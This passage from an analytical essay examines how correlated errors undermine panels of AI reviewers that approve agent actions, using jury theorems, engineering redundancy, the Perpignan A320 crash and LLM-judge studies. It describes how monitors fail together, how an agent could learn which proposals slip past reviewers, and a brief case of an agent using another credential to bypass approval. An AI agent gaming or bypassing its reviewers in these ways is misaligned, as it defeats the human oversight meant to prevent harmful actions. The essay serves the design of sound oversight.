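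The same error model gives the worst result under unanimity and the best under a 2-of-3 rule, because the share of harmful actions that fools both reviewers in any given pair is fixed at 2.8%. With that share fixed, each percentage point of harmful actions that fools all three reviewers lowers the share that a 2-of-3 rule approves by two points.

The choice of model can also change the decision. If H is 10,000 times C, unanimity is worse than a ban in the first three models but slightly better in the fourth, where its expected loss is 0.86C. An operator who knew only that the correlation was 0.2 couldn't tell whether to let the agent delete production volumes.

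The rate at which the reviewers disagree can't distinguish the four models either, because three reviewers disagree on 21.6% of proposals in all of them. An independent panel would disagree on 27%, so the comparison that Sasahara and colleagues suggest would show only that the reviewers aren't independent. To tell the models apart, the operator has to count the harmful test actions that every reviewer approved, and these are rare. In a test with 100 harmful actions, the shared-judgment model predicts about two such cases and the fourth model predicts about 0.6, so a single test of that size can't reliably distinguish them.

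### What the theorems for dependent votes prove

Ladha's theorem of 1992, as Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it, drops two of Condorcet's premises. Voters may differ in accuracy, and their votes may depend on one another in any way. The theorem still assumes that voters are right more than half the time on average, and it uses only their individual accuracies and the covariances between pairs of votes. Let *d* be the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of n, and let *V* be the variance of the number of correct votes. The majority is then right with probability at least

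*d*² / (*V* + *d*²)

Positive correlation increases *V* and weakens the guarantee. In the running example with a correlation of 0.2, the theorem guarantees only 79% accuracy for three reviewers, while the shared-judgment model gives 95.8%. Even with unlimited reviewers, the guarantee is just below the 90% accuracy of a single reviewer. The guarantee is often far below the true figure because the theorem covers every possible form of dependence.

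The guarantee approaches 100% if the average correlation falls towards zero as the panel grows. According to the literature review in Braha and de Aguiar's *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Pivato proved a related result for large electorates in 2017 and showed that this condition can hold in a social network where correlations are mostly local. The condition is harder to justify for a panel of AI models with similar training, since adding another similar model does not reduce the average correlation. Peleg and Zamir, in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the majority to become almost certain to be correct as the group grows, assuming that jurors vote on their own information rather than strategically.

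Ladha's second theorem, from 1993, adds the premise that voters are interchangeable, so the probability of a set of votes depends only on how many are correct. Braha and de Aguiar explain that he then treats votes as independent once a common factor is fixed. Under broad conditions, a majority is still more likely to be right than a single voter, but its advantage shrinks as correlation increases.

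To apply the same approach to unanimity, let *Q* be the error rate that all reviewers share on a particular harmful action, which is high for a well-disguised action and low for an obvious one. The chance that all n reviewers approve is the average of *Q*ⁿ across harmful actions. This is never lower than the nth power of the average *Q*, which is the rate for independent errors, so differences in difficulty can only make unanimity less safe. The rate of wrongful approvals has a minimum above zero only if some harmful actions have *Q* equal to 1, meaning that every reviewer is certain to approve them. This is true of 2% of harmful actions in the shared-judgment model but of none in the beta-binomial model, where wrongful approvals keep falling slowly towards zero as reviewers are added.

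According to Braha and de Aguiar, Berg (1993) assumed an urn process like the one above in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* and showed that strong positive correlation can prevent the majority from approaching certainty. With the urn described earlier, even an enormous panel deciding by majority would approve about 2.3% of harmful actions. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (Berg, 1996) showed that adding voters does not always make the majority more accurate when the correlation between pairs is fairly strong. Kaniovski and Zaigraev's formula implies that for three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than one reviewer once the correlation exceeds one third.

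The limit can be much lower with an opinion leader. Karge restates an earlier theorem as a condition on correlation. For reviewers as accurate as these, a majority vote is certain to approach perfect accuracy as the group grows only if the correlation is below about 0.198. At 0.2, each reviewer is slightly more likely than not to be wrong when the leader is wrong, so the majority in a large enough group would almost always repeat the leader's mistakes and wrongly approve about 10% of harmful actions. In the shared-judgment model, with the same correlation, it would approve only 2%.

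Negative correlation, which means that when one reviewer is wrong the others are more likely than usual to be right, helps a majority rule most. If no two reviewers in the running example ever make a mistake on the same action, the correlation is about −0.11 and a 2-of-3 rule makes no errors. Unanimity would also stop every harmful action, but it would refuse 30% of safe ones, slightly more than with independent errors.

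Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example in which a randomly selected bare majority of voters is right each time, so the majority never errs even though each voter in a large panel is right only slightly more than half the time. Large panels can't have strongly negative correlation between every pair of voters, however, because the average correlation among n equally accurate voters can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). Arrhenius and Markström leave open whether choosing jurors with different moral outlooks would produce negative correlation or at least reduce positive correlation. For approval panels, the equivalent would be to choose reviewers who check for different kinds of harm.

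### The paradox of unanimity

When errors are correlated, another vote for the same answer can make that answer less likely to be right. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, illustrate this with police line-ups. In their model, a witness at a fair line-up identifies the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. At a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, a witness identifies the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and half of suspects are guilty, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%.

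The shared-judgment model produces the same effect.

| Unanimous approvals | Odds that the action is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 891 to 1 |
| 2 | about 2,930 to 1 |
| 3 | about 3,630 to 1 |
| 5 | about 3,230 to 1 |
| 10 | about 2,270 to 1 |
| Unlimited | approaching 891 to 1 |

Members of a large panel who judge independently seldom all approve an action, even a safe one. The larger a unanimous panel is, the more likely it is that its members shared one judgment, and a shared judgment is no stronger evidence of safety than one reviewer's approval.

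When a hidden fault affects all the reviewers together, further approvals can lower the odds that a proposal is safe. Suppose that on 1% of proposals, a fault such as a false display makes every reviewer approve regardless of the facts. The odds of safety then peak at about 6,590 to 1 after three approvals and fall with further approvals towards 99 to 1, the odds before any vote. If each reviewer instead had a separate 1% chance of such a fault, every approval would multiply the odds by about 8.3.

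Confidence falls only if properly working reviewers sometimes refuse safe actions. Otherwise it levels off. Gunn and colleagues show this with a test for prime numbers that always passes a prime and passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. If *p* is the chance that a memory error has made the program pass everything, a composite number can pass *k* rounds with probability up to 4⁻ᵏ × (1 − *p*) + *p*. This has the same form as the shared-judgment formula, and no number of rounds brings it below *p*. Confidence can also recover after falling if votes still carry a little information during the fault, because enough of them will eventually establish whether the action is safe.

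Gunn and colleagues connect the paradox to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that freed a defendant if every judge found him guilty of a capital crime. The shared-judgment model would justify a similar rule for AI actions. With five reviewers, a 4-to-1 vote for approval gives odds of safety of 72,171 to 1, while a 5-to-0 vote gives only about 3,230 to 1, because a split vote can happen only if the reviewers judged separately. If H were 10,000 times C, the operator should approve the action after the split vote and block it after the unanimous one.

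That advice depends on the reviewers' errors being either completely shared or completely independent. In the beta-binomial model, a 5-to-0 vote gives odds of about 22,900 to 1 and a 4-to-1 vote only about 1,470 to 1, so unanimity is much stronger evidence. A rule that required dissent would also be easy to exploit, since a reviewer who wanted an action to pass could vote against it. It would be safer to test for the fault directly by adding known harmful actions to the queue and counting how many are approved unanimously.

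## Voting redundancy in engineered systems

Engineers have built voting systems for dangerous machinery for decades, and some have published figures on how often the voters fail together. A chemical plant, for example, may have two or three channels that can trigger an emergency shutdown, each with its own pressure sensor and wiring. Engineers choose how many channels must signal danger before the plant shuts down, which is the same kind of choice as setting k.

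### Counting votes to stop

Engineers write such an arrangement as M-out-of-N, where M is the number of the N channels that must vote to shut down. An approval rule instead counts votes to go ahead. In a 1-out-of-2 system, either channel can stop the plant, which corresponds to an approval rule that requires both of two reviewers. In a 2-out-of-2 system, both channels must vote to stop the plant, so the corresponding approval rule requires only one of two reviewers. A 2-out-of-3 system corresponds to an approval rule that requires two of three reviewers.

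A shutdown system can fail to stop a dangerous process, which corresponds to a wrongful approval, or it can stop a safe one, which engineers call a spurious trip and which corresponds to a wrongful refusal. In the table below, each channel has the same 10% error rates as the reviewers in the running example, and errors are independent. Real channels are far more reliable.

| Shutdown arrangement | Equivalent approval rule | Fails to act in danger | Acts needlessly |
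|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| 1-out-of-2 | 2-of-2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2-out-of-2 | 1-of-2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A 1-out-of-2 system suits a plant where a missed shutdown could kill people and a restart is cheap. A 2-out-of-2 system may be better where needless stops are very expensive and the danger is modest. Many operators pay for a third channel because 2-out-of-3 reduces both kinds of error. In the earlier deletion example, a wrongful approval is 10,000 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Requiring two independent reviewers to approve each deletion gives an expected loss of 1.19C per proposal, slightly worse than the 0.99C lost by banning such deletions.

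A third channel also makes maintenance easier. While technicians test one channel of a 2-out-of-3 system, they can count it as a vote to stop, which leaves a 1-out-of-2 system, or as a vote to continue, which leaves a 2-out-of-2 system. An approval panel needs a similar policy for a reviewer who is asleep. If her missing vote counts as a refusal, both other reviewers must approve, so wrongful approvals fall to 1% and wrongful refusals rise to 19%. If her vote counts as an approval, wrongful approvals rise to 19%.

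All of this assumes that stopping is safe, which depends on the machine. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that each run a pair of separately written programs and compare the results. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turns the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnects the computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. Two programs are enough in both cases because each system has a safe fallback when they disagree. An aircraft's main flight controls can't switch off in the air, so engineers need a way to identify the faulty channel, which usually requires at least three channels.

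### Triple redundancy and its voter

Suppose three identical units each work with probability r and fail independently, and a voter passes on whatever output at least two of them give. All three work with probability r³, and exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding these gives the reliability of the whole system:

3r² − 2r³

Subtracting the reliability of one unit, r, from that of the triple-redundant system leaves r(2r − 1)(1 − r). The first and last factors are positive for any r between 0 and 1, so triple redundancy beats a single unit only when r is above one half, which is Condorcet's condition for three voters. With r at 0.9, the triple-redundant system's reliability is 97.2%, as before, and with r at 0.4 it is only 35.2%.

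If units fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, each one's reliability falls below one half after about 69% of its average life. From then on, a system of three units that works by majority vote is less likely to be working than a single unit. The triple system's average life is also only five sixths of a single unit's. Triple redundancy therefore suits missions that are short compared with the life of the parts, or systems that technicians can repair.

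The voter can fail too. If each of three units works with probability r and the voter works with probability w, a majority-vote system has reliability w × (3r² − 2r³), and adding units cannot raise its reliability above w. When each unit works 90% of the time, the voter must work more than about 92.6% of the time for the system to be more reliable than a single unit. When each unit works 99.9% of the time, a voter with the same reliability cancels the entire gain. Engineers therefore keep voters very simple or use three of them.

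In an approval system, the voter is the software that counts approvals and releases the action. If an agent can edit the stored votes or find another credential that works, as the agent at PocketOS did, even three excellent reviewers give no protection. One remedy is for each reviewer to sign the proposal cryptographically and for the cloud provider to check the signatures just before it carries out a deletion. The operator then has to trust only the program that performs the deletion, which it already had to trust.

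### The beta factor

Independent failures are an optimistic assumption for hardware as well. A flood can reach three pumps in the same room, and a technician who calibrates one sensor wrongly may repeat the mistake on the others. Engineers often summarise this risk with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from causes that disable all the channels at once. If one channel fails to act with probability *q*, a 1-out-of-2 system fails to act with probability of about

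β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

This is nearly the same as the shared-judgment model, with β in place of *s*. Real channels have much lower error rates than the reviewers in the running example, so the shared part matters even more. The next table shows failures to act per million emergencies when a single channel would fail in 1,000 of them.

| β | 1-out-of-2 | 2-out-of-3 | 1-out-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.001 |
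| 1% | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 102 | 100 |

With β at 10%, a second channel reduces failures about tenfold and a third adds almost nothing. Adding channels can't improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score factors such as how far apart the channels are, whether they use different technology, and how staff maintain them. The resulting β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 2010 edition adjusts β for the voting arrangement, halving it for 1-out-of-3 and multiplying it by 1.5 for 2-out-of-3, because some causes disable two channels but not the third. Nuclear risk analysts have often started from about 10% when they lacked data from the plant. For larger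 groups, they use models with more parameters, such as the chance that a cause affecting two pumps also affects a third.

Even the low end of these ranges removes most of the benefit of independence. In the running example, requiring unanimity was better than banning the 10,000-to-1 deletions only if the shared fraction was below about 6.4%. A panel of reviewers as closely linked as the worst sensors in the checklist would exceed that limit. The checklist scores also rest largely on engineering judgment, because shared failures are too rare at most plants to measure β directly.

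### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The standard uses β for random hardware failures. Software design mistakes are different because every copy of the program contains them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* likewise notes that physical wear can affect components independently, but that this gives no assurance about design faults. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the results. The high cost of writing several versions confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have now made extra versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting again.

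Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities a specification for part of an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The students produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California.

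Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

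The published counts also show how three programs picked at random would do, averaged over every possible choice of three.

| Failures per million tests | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Majority voting would still have reduced failures about 19-fold. A β of 5%, which is within the range engineers use for hardware, would give roughly the same reduction. Unanimity is defeated when all three programs fail together, which was rare but about 7,000 times as common as it would be if the programs failed independently. The figures may slightly understate the benefit of majority voting, because two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which a voter could detect.

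Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with other programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so separating them didn't help either.

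Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, arguing that a stricter development process would have prevented many of the shared faults and that student programs were a poor guide to industrial software. Knight and Leveson had anticipated some of these objections. They noted that many of the students had already worked as programmers, and estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of operation. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused some critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

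The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for one small program, and they said this did not mean N-version programming doesn't work. The 19-fold improvement supports the critics' view that voting can be worthwhile. But an engineer who had assumed independence would have expected an improvement of more than 600-fold, and nothing in the criticism supports that figure.

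Better-written programs might fail together less often, but it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. Approval panels face a milder version of this problem. To be 95% confident that a unanimous panel approves fewer than one in 1,000 harmful actions, an operator would need to test it on about 3,000 harmful actions and see no wrongful approvals.

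### Hard inputs and different methods

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained why programmers who never communicate should be expected to fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For any particular input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

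probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failure if failures were independent, and the variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence, even if the teams had no contact. The same is true of reviewers whose shared error rate changes from one harmful action to another.

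Knight and Leveson's data fit this explanation. A randomly chosen program failed on 0.07% of tests, but once one program had failed, a second had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same test. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the failures to their causes and found that some programs failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes, so correcting one common misconception would not have prevented those joint failures.

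Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allowed for two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that a program from each method fails is then

(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

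If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the earlier example of disguised actions, two reviewers both approve 3.8% of harmful actions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. An operator could replace one reviewer with an automated check that has the same error rates but is less reliable on the tenth of harmful actions for which its records are out of date, instead of the disguised tenth. The reviewer and the check would both approve only 0.69% of harmful actions if these two groups don't overlap, but 3.8% again if they are identical.

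An operator who can't tell which of two methods is better still has a reason to mix them. Because θ_A² + θ_B² is never smaller than 2θ_Aθ_B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair that both use A and a pair that both use B. But the mixed pair may still fail together more often than it would if the failures were independent, since two teams with different programming languages may struggle with the same geometry. Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers should stop relying on chance for diversity and, like hardware designers, look for specific causes of joint failure and change the design to remove them.

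### Two frozen sensors off Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before a German airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

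Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) quotes the BEA's final report on how two of the sensors failed. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got inside sensors 1 and 2. The water froze at about 32,000 feet, and the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, normal values for cruising. The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the two readings were plausible and close together.

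A report by Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), on a similar incident explains the voting logic for the closely related A321. The flight-control computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that is too far from it. While sensors 1 and 2 remain accepted, the computers use only those two. If the correct third sensor had read 16 degrees, for example, the average would have been 8. The correct reading would have differed from the average by 8 degrees and the frozen ones by only about 4, so the computers would have rejected the working sensor.

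Near the end of the flight, the crew tested the automatic stall protection. Airbus's manual for such checks set a minimum altitude of about 10,000 feet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the crew began at about 4,000. The captain slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did because the two frozen sensors still showed a safe angle. At 99 knots, sensor 3 set off the stall warning. The captain applied full power, but the automatic trim had moved the tail stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and nobody moved it back by hand. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

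The voting logic was only one of several causes. The crew had no training for this kind of test, and more height would have given them more time to recover. They also missed an earlier message to check the aircraft's weight. It appeared because one computer's estimate, based on the angle of attack, diverged from another's, based on the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. That comparison used a different method, as Littlewood and Miller would recommend, and it detected the problem.

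The same kind of fault caused the opposite error in the incident the BFU investigated. In November 2014, sensors 1 and 2 froze on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Stall protection starts at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster, and that angle eventually fell below the frozen readings. The protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain stopped it. A fault message then pointed to sensor 3, so the crew switched off the data unit for the one sensor that was working. They regained normal control only after technicians on the ground looked at the actual readings and the crew switched off the data unit for one of the frozen sensors.

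If most of the sensors freeze, the system can either fail to act or act needlessly, depending on where they freeze. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation requires this family of aircraft to have new flight-control computers or software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once, but it does not add a fourth sensor. The equivalent for an approval panel would be to check that reviewers still respond when the facts change, for example by showing them the same proposal with a live database in place of a test copy.

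### From components to reviewers

The arithmetic of thresholds and shared failures applies to reviewers as well as components, but the numbers don't transfer. The IEC checklist scores cable routes and maintenance procedures, and Knight and Leveson's 5% came from 27 people solving a geometry problem. Neither gives a good estimate of β for three AI models, so the operator has to measure how often those models approve the same harmful actions.

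Even a good measurement can mislead if the proposals change. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, and ice forms regardless of which sensors would reveal it. But an AI agent writes the proposals that its reviewers see. If it learns from past refusals which explanations get through, its harmful proposals may become mostly the kind that reviewers find hard to judge. The three reviewers in the disguised-action example unanimously approve 2.2% of harmful actions on average, but 21.6% if all the harmful actions are disguised, and a panel could have this weakness even if it passed every random test.

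Components also don't adapt to the voting rule. A pressure sensor gives the same reading whether it is alone or one of three, but a person may read a proposal less carefully if two colleagues will read it too. Reviewers can also deceive deliberately, which sensors can't do, so the failure rates engineers use for components don't cover deception.

One clear advantage of reviewers over components is that they can give reasons. The A320's computers could compare three sensor readings but could not determine why one differed. A reviewer who refuses a deletion can point to the record of a live database, and the others can check it before the panel counts the votes. Off Perpignan, anyone who had looked into why sensor 3 differed could have seen that the other two had not moved for about 40 minutes.

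## How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

An operator can rent AI models from several developers within minutes and use them as reviewers. Each added reviewer helps less the more often it approves the same harmful actions as the others. Most research measures how much models' mistakes overlap on test questions, but some recent experiments use actions that an agent might propose.

### Why separately built models err together

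Developers train language models largely on text from the public internet, so rival models learn from many of the same pages and the mistakes in them. Developers then adjust the models in similar ways, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Nearly all the models use the same basic design, the transformer. Some developers train new models on text that older models wrote, which can pass mistakes along. Others start from a base model that another company has published.

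*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, and suggests shared data, training methods and design as reasons. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, forecasters who independently picked numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86.

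An operator who wants three AI reviewers could run one model three times, choose three models from one family, or choose models from three developers. Running one model again mostly reproduces its mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had three Claude models judge about 100 agent actions a second time, one by one instead of in batches of ten. Each model repeated its earlier decision on whether to stop an action 88% to 94% of the time. A second run can therefore catch a random error, but not one that comes from a misconception. Retraining the model with a different random seed adds little more independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared two fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different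 models.

Models from the same family can make almost the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of Meta's Llama models, one text-only and one that also takes images, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models from different companies may not be different either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

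When two of the 71 models on that leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other.

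Models clearly share misconceptions, but the relevant measure for an approval panel is how often two reviewers are both wrong about the same action, because two wrong reviewers always agree in a yes-or-no vote.

### Nine judges and three sets of 1,000 items

Kohli, who estimated that nine AI judges amount to two effective votes, measured that. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and treated the most common human answer as correct. Each item in the main dataset, MNLI, consists of two short texts, and the judge decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open.

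| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The best single judge matched the panel on the main dataset and beat it on the other two, but an operator would have needed to know some of the answers already to identify that judge. On the main dataset, six of the nine judges each made the majority vote less accurate than it would have been without them.

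For the last column, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then simulated judges that voted independently but gave each answer as often as the real judges did in each group. This baseline accounts for differences in difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on the main dataset, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. Difficulty may explain more of the gap than Kohli measured, because an item can be hard for models and easy for people. Yang used other reviewers' errors to measure difficulty and attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to it, depending on the method. An operator gains little from knowing how many joint failures are due to difficulty, since a harmful action gets through whatever the cause.

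All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with about 99.98% expected from independent judges.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

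Kohli also estimates that human panels would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. The human figure comes from drawing ten labels at random from the crowd's answers to each item. Labels count as correct when they match the majority of that same crowd, which favours the humans. Three engineers who learned their jobs on the same team could easily be less independent than strangers from a crowd.

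The usual ways of adding variety made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. The two judges with the most similar errors (a correlation of 0.60) came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

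Kohli scored majority votes, but a veto rule gives a different picture of the same data. Suppose a system acts on an answer only if all nine judges give it. On the main dataset it would act on 319 items and be wrong on 29, whereas the best single judge would act on all 1,000 and be wrong on 282. Requiring unanimity would therefore prevent about nine-tenths of the wrong actions, but also block 428 of the 718 right ones. A test on legal questions shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a panel whose majority vote is less accurate than its best member can still be useful for raising objections.

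### More capable models share more of their mistakes

As models improve they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after accounting for developer, architecture and size.

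Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. An approval panel faces a similar risk if its reviewers resemble the agent, because a mistaken belief that leads the agent to propose a harmful deletion may also lead a similar model to approve it.

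Hossain and colleagues tested newer models than Kohli's. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. The three made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The last two columns below come from applying the earlier correlation formula to the published averages.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong | If independent |
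|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 12% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 0.6% |

The panel with the most correlated errors is also the one whose members are least often wrong together, so choosing reviewers for low correlation alone would be a mistake. But adding a second frontier model helps far less than its accuracy suggests. It reduces the errors that get through from 8% to 4.8%, while the rate would fall to 0.6% if the two models made errors independently.

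Mixing strong and weak models can help a veto rule. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. By the same arithmetic, two average frontier judges from the six that Hossain and colleagues tested would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items. One of those judges and an average small model would both be wrong on about 4.8%. So a model that is wrong a third of the time can be as good a second safeguard as one that is wrong 11% of the time, though it would also block many more correct answers.

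### Votes on agents' actions

Yang's experiment is much closer to the approval problem. It uses 1,119 written examples of agent actions, each with a known correct verdict, and a reviewer should block 560 of them. Four language models reviewed the examples, along with an automated check that searches the text of each action for 174 suspicious patterns. In the table, a harmful action counts as approved if every reviewer listed allowed it, with or without a warning.

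| Reviewers who must all approve | Harmful actions approved | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 59 of 560 (10.5%) | n/a |
| Claude Haiku and Opus | 29 (5.2%) | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 (4.6%) | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus and the pattern check | 7 (1.3%) | 1.4% |
| All four models and the pattern check | 2 (0.4%) | under 0.001% |

Haiku and Opus each miss about one harmful action in ten, like the reviewers in the running example, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.43. Requiring approval from both halves the number of wrongful approvals compared with using Haiku alone. Requiring Sonnet's approval too prevents only three more wrongful approvals.

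Using other developers' models helped little. On the 431 harmful actions that DeepSeek's model also reviewed, its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with each other. OpenAI's model seemed to help more, but this was partly because it often referred actions to a human. The four models together approved only five harmful actions if those referrals count as stopping the action, but 19 if nobody is there to handle the referrals.

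The pattern check added more because it works differently from the models and can catch errors they share. It is not a strong reviewer by itself, and it missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other areas its rules did not target. Yang detected no correlation between the check's misses and the models', but a planned statistical test failed to establish that they were independent. On another team's collection, where every reviewer missed most of the harmful actions, the pattern check's errors were only about halfway between fully shared and independent.

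A reviewer's own accuracy was a poor guide to its value on the panel. Adding rules for cloud services cut the pattern check's misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three models had let through. An operator deciding whether to add a reviewer should count the harmful actions it stops that the existing panel would approve.

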